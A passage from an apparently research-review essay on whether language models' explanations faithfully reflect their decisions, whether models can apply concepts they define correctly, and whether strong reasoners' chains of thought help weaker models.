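In the Qwen 3 family, the explanations became more useful with every increase in model size. In Gemma 3, nearly all the improvement came between the two smallest models. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering once a model passes a modest level of capability. Reasoning at length made Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations only slightly more useful than not reasoning at all, and it made no reliable difference to GPT-5.2's.

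The levelling off could also come from the predictors, which were mostly small or mid-sized models. If a stronger model's decisions depend on subtler factors, a weaker model may not be able to apply even a correct explanation to the next case. The study can't separate this from a real limit on the stronger models' self-knowledge.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found a more consistent trend in a larger study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. They tested 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted words into questions, as Cheah and colleagues later did, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the words that changed the answer.

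For example, a Qwen model was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground near someone entering a building, and had to decide whether this implied that he was outdoors. It first answered, with near certainty, that the text left the matter open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", it answered with 94% confidence that he was outdoors, and explained that he was sweeping the ground. The explanation didn't mention the word that had changed the model's answer.

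Counting how often explanations mention such words isn't enough, because a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. Suppose researchers insert 100 words, of which 10 change the answer:

| | Mentions, of 10 words that mattered | Mentions, of 90 words that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 72 |
| Model B | 5 | 9 |

Model A mentions more of the words that mattered, but it mentions 80% of the others as well, so its explanations don't help a reader pick out the causes. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the correlation between a word's having mattered and the explanation's mentioning it. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of important words that the explanations mention and omit, and *c* and *d* are the same for unimportant words, the correlation is:

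φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

This gives 0 for Model A and about 0.35 for Model B. Counting only mentions of the words that mattered, as many hint tests do, would reverse their ranking.

The correlation has a weakness of its own, because it also depends on how many of the inserted words matter. The researchers therefore added another measure, in which they prompt a model for short and long explanations and combine the results into one score. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure.

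In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model, were more faithful than those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured faithfulness by having a language model edit concepts in a question, such as a person's identity or behaviour, and comparing how much each concept affected the answers with how much the explanations implied it did. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in their training as well as their ability.

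| Study | What the researchers measured | In larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | How often the answer depends on the written reasoning | Fell on most tasks |
| Siegel and colleagues | Whether explanations pick out the inserted words that changed the answer | Rose |
| Mayne and colleagues | Whether explanations help others predict the model | Rose among small models, then no clear trend |
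| Matton and colleagues | Whether explanations give each concept its true influence | Fell across three models |

These results conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Siegel and colleagues distinguish *causal faithfulness*, which requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the explanation to describe how the model decided. An able model might answer an easy question without relying on its written reasoning, then correctly say which word decided the answer. It would score badly on Lanham and colleagues' measure and well on Siegel and colleagues'. A weaker model might get the opposite scores if it relied on its written argument but didn't mention the hint that shaped that argument.

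The range of models also matters. Many of the models Siegel and colleagues studied were very small, and Mayne and colleagues found their clearest gains among small models too. Both results could come from the same early improvement, when models first learn to write a coherent explanation. The studies also used different questions. An odd word such as "greyish" is easy to mention, but a model may have learned to avoid saying that a person's identity influenced its answer, which is the kind of influence Matton and colleagues looked for in their questions about social bias.

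Among weaker models, those with more ability seem to explain the causes of their answers more accurately, but the evidence doesn't show that accuracy keeps rising among stronger models. The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

If giving good reasons is a sign of intelligence, a model that explains a concept well should usually be able to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised this when asked.

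The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they misapplied a concept they had just defined correctly.

| Task | Average error rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

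The first row gives plain error rates. The paper doubles them so that 100% stands for guessing, because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If someone can define a haiku clearly, they say, we can be confident that she understands haikus. A model may fail in ways that no person would, so passing the same exam doesn't necessarily show that it understands. They call passing without understanding *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

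*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The researchers didn't test any people, so their results can't show how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. That is a fair point about the first task, but the post halves the figures for all three tasks, and the paper doubled only the first. The other two error rates are about 40% without any doubling.

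Even without a human comparison, the results weaken the case for treating a model's explanations as a sign of ability. Nearly every model could define nearly every concept, so a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use it, and asking for an example would have been a better test.

Newer models seem better at judging their own examples. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could produce something with a required property and then judge whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept.

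The models did worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" the right answer, and then answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, but GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from chance. This test differs from the earlier one, and a low score could mean that the model rewrote the question badly or answered it badly. A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. On medical questions, the models that agreed with themselves more were more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified.

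*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models that can say what a person knows also use that information, for instance to predict what the person will do. On one set of stories, models did much worse at these applied tasks than at direct questions about what the person knew. On another, the gap was between −0.8 and 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at one of the applied tasks than at the direct questions. Better prompts closed part of the gap, so some failures happened because the models didn't use knowledge they had.

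*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models in a classic economic game in which rival sellers choose where to set up along a street. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only 1 of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. Under the most helpful instructions, it described the right strategy in 7 of 27 cases and carried it out in 7, but in 4 of the cases where it described the right strategy, it did something else. The gap between explaining and doing has therefore narrowed in some newer models but not disappeared, and it depends heavily on the task.

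### Whether strong reasoners teach well

A person who reasons well may still leave out steps that a beginner needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether this is also true of models. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of each chain and measured how often those models then solved the problem. They used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so a strong model couldn't score higher just by being right more often.

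| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4th |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning helps, and conclude that the best reasoners tend to be less helpful. But this result depends heavily on OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. Ranking all 12 models by accuracy and by helpfulness gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which becomes about +0.27 without those two. With so few models, neither rank correlation is reliably different from zero. It seems that good reasoning and helpful reasoning are largely separate, and that a model such as Kimi-K2-Thinking can do well at both.

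Length explains some of the differences. GPT-OSS writes concisely, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought that often repeat themselves and change direction. These longer chains seem to give a weaker model more material to use.

Helpful reasoning also made some mistakes easier to catch. When a weak model classified a chain of thought in mathematics as correct or incorrect, it produced fewer false alarms if the reasoning came from a model that ranked high for helpfulness. On the science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, perhaps because the weak models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the facts.

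A model that solves a problem with the help of another model's reasoning may only be copying the answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models parts of a stronger model's reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When the weaker models had to answer at once, the reasoning had already stated the answer in 94.5% of the cases where they first got a problem right, so they were mostly copying. When they could continue reasoning by themselves, their first success came before the answer appeared in the stronger model's reasoning in 88% of cases.

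Partial reasoning can therefore help a weaker model that is allowed to continue from it. Roytburg and colleagues let their weaker models continue reasoning too, and the rankings stayed similar when they left out every portion that contained the answer, so copying doesn't explain their results. But both studies tested the weaker models on the same problems that the stronger models had worked through. Michie's test of a good teacher was whether pupils do better on new cases, and a stronger model's reasoning could help a weaker model solve one problem without helping it solve others.
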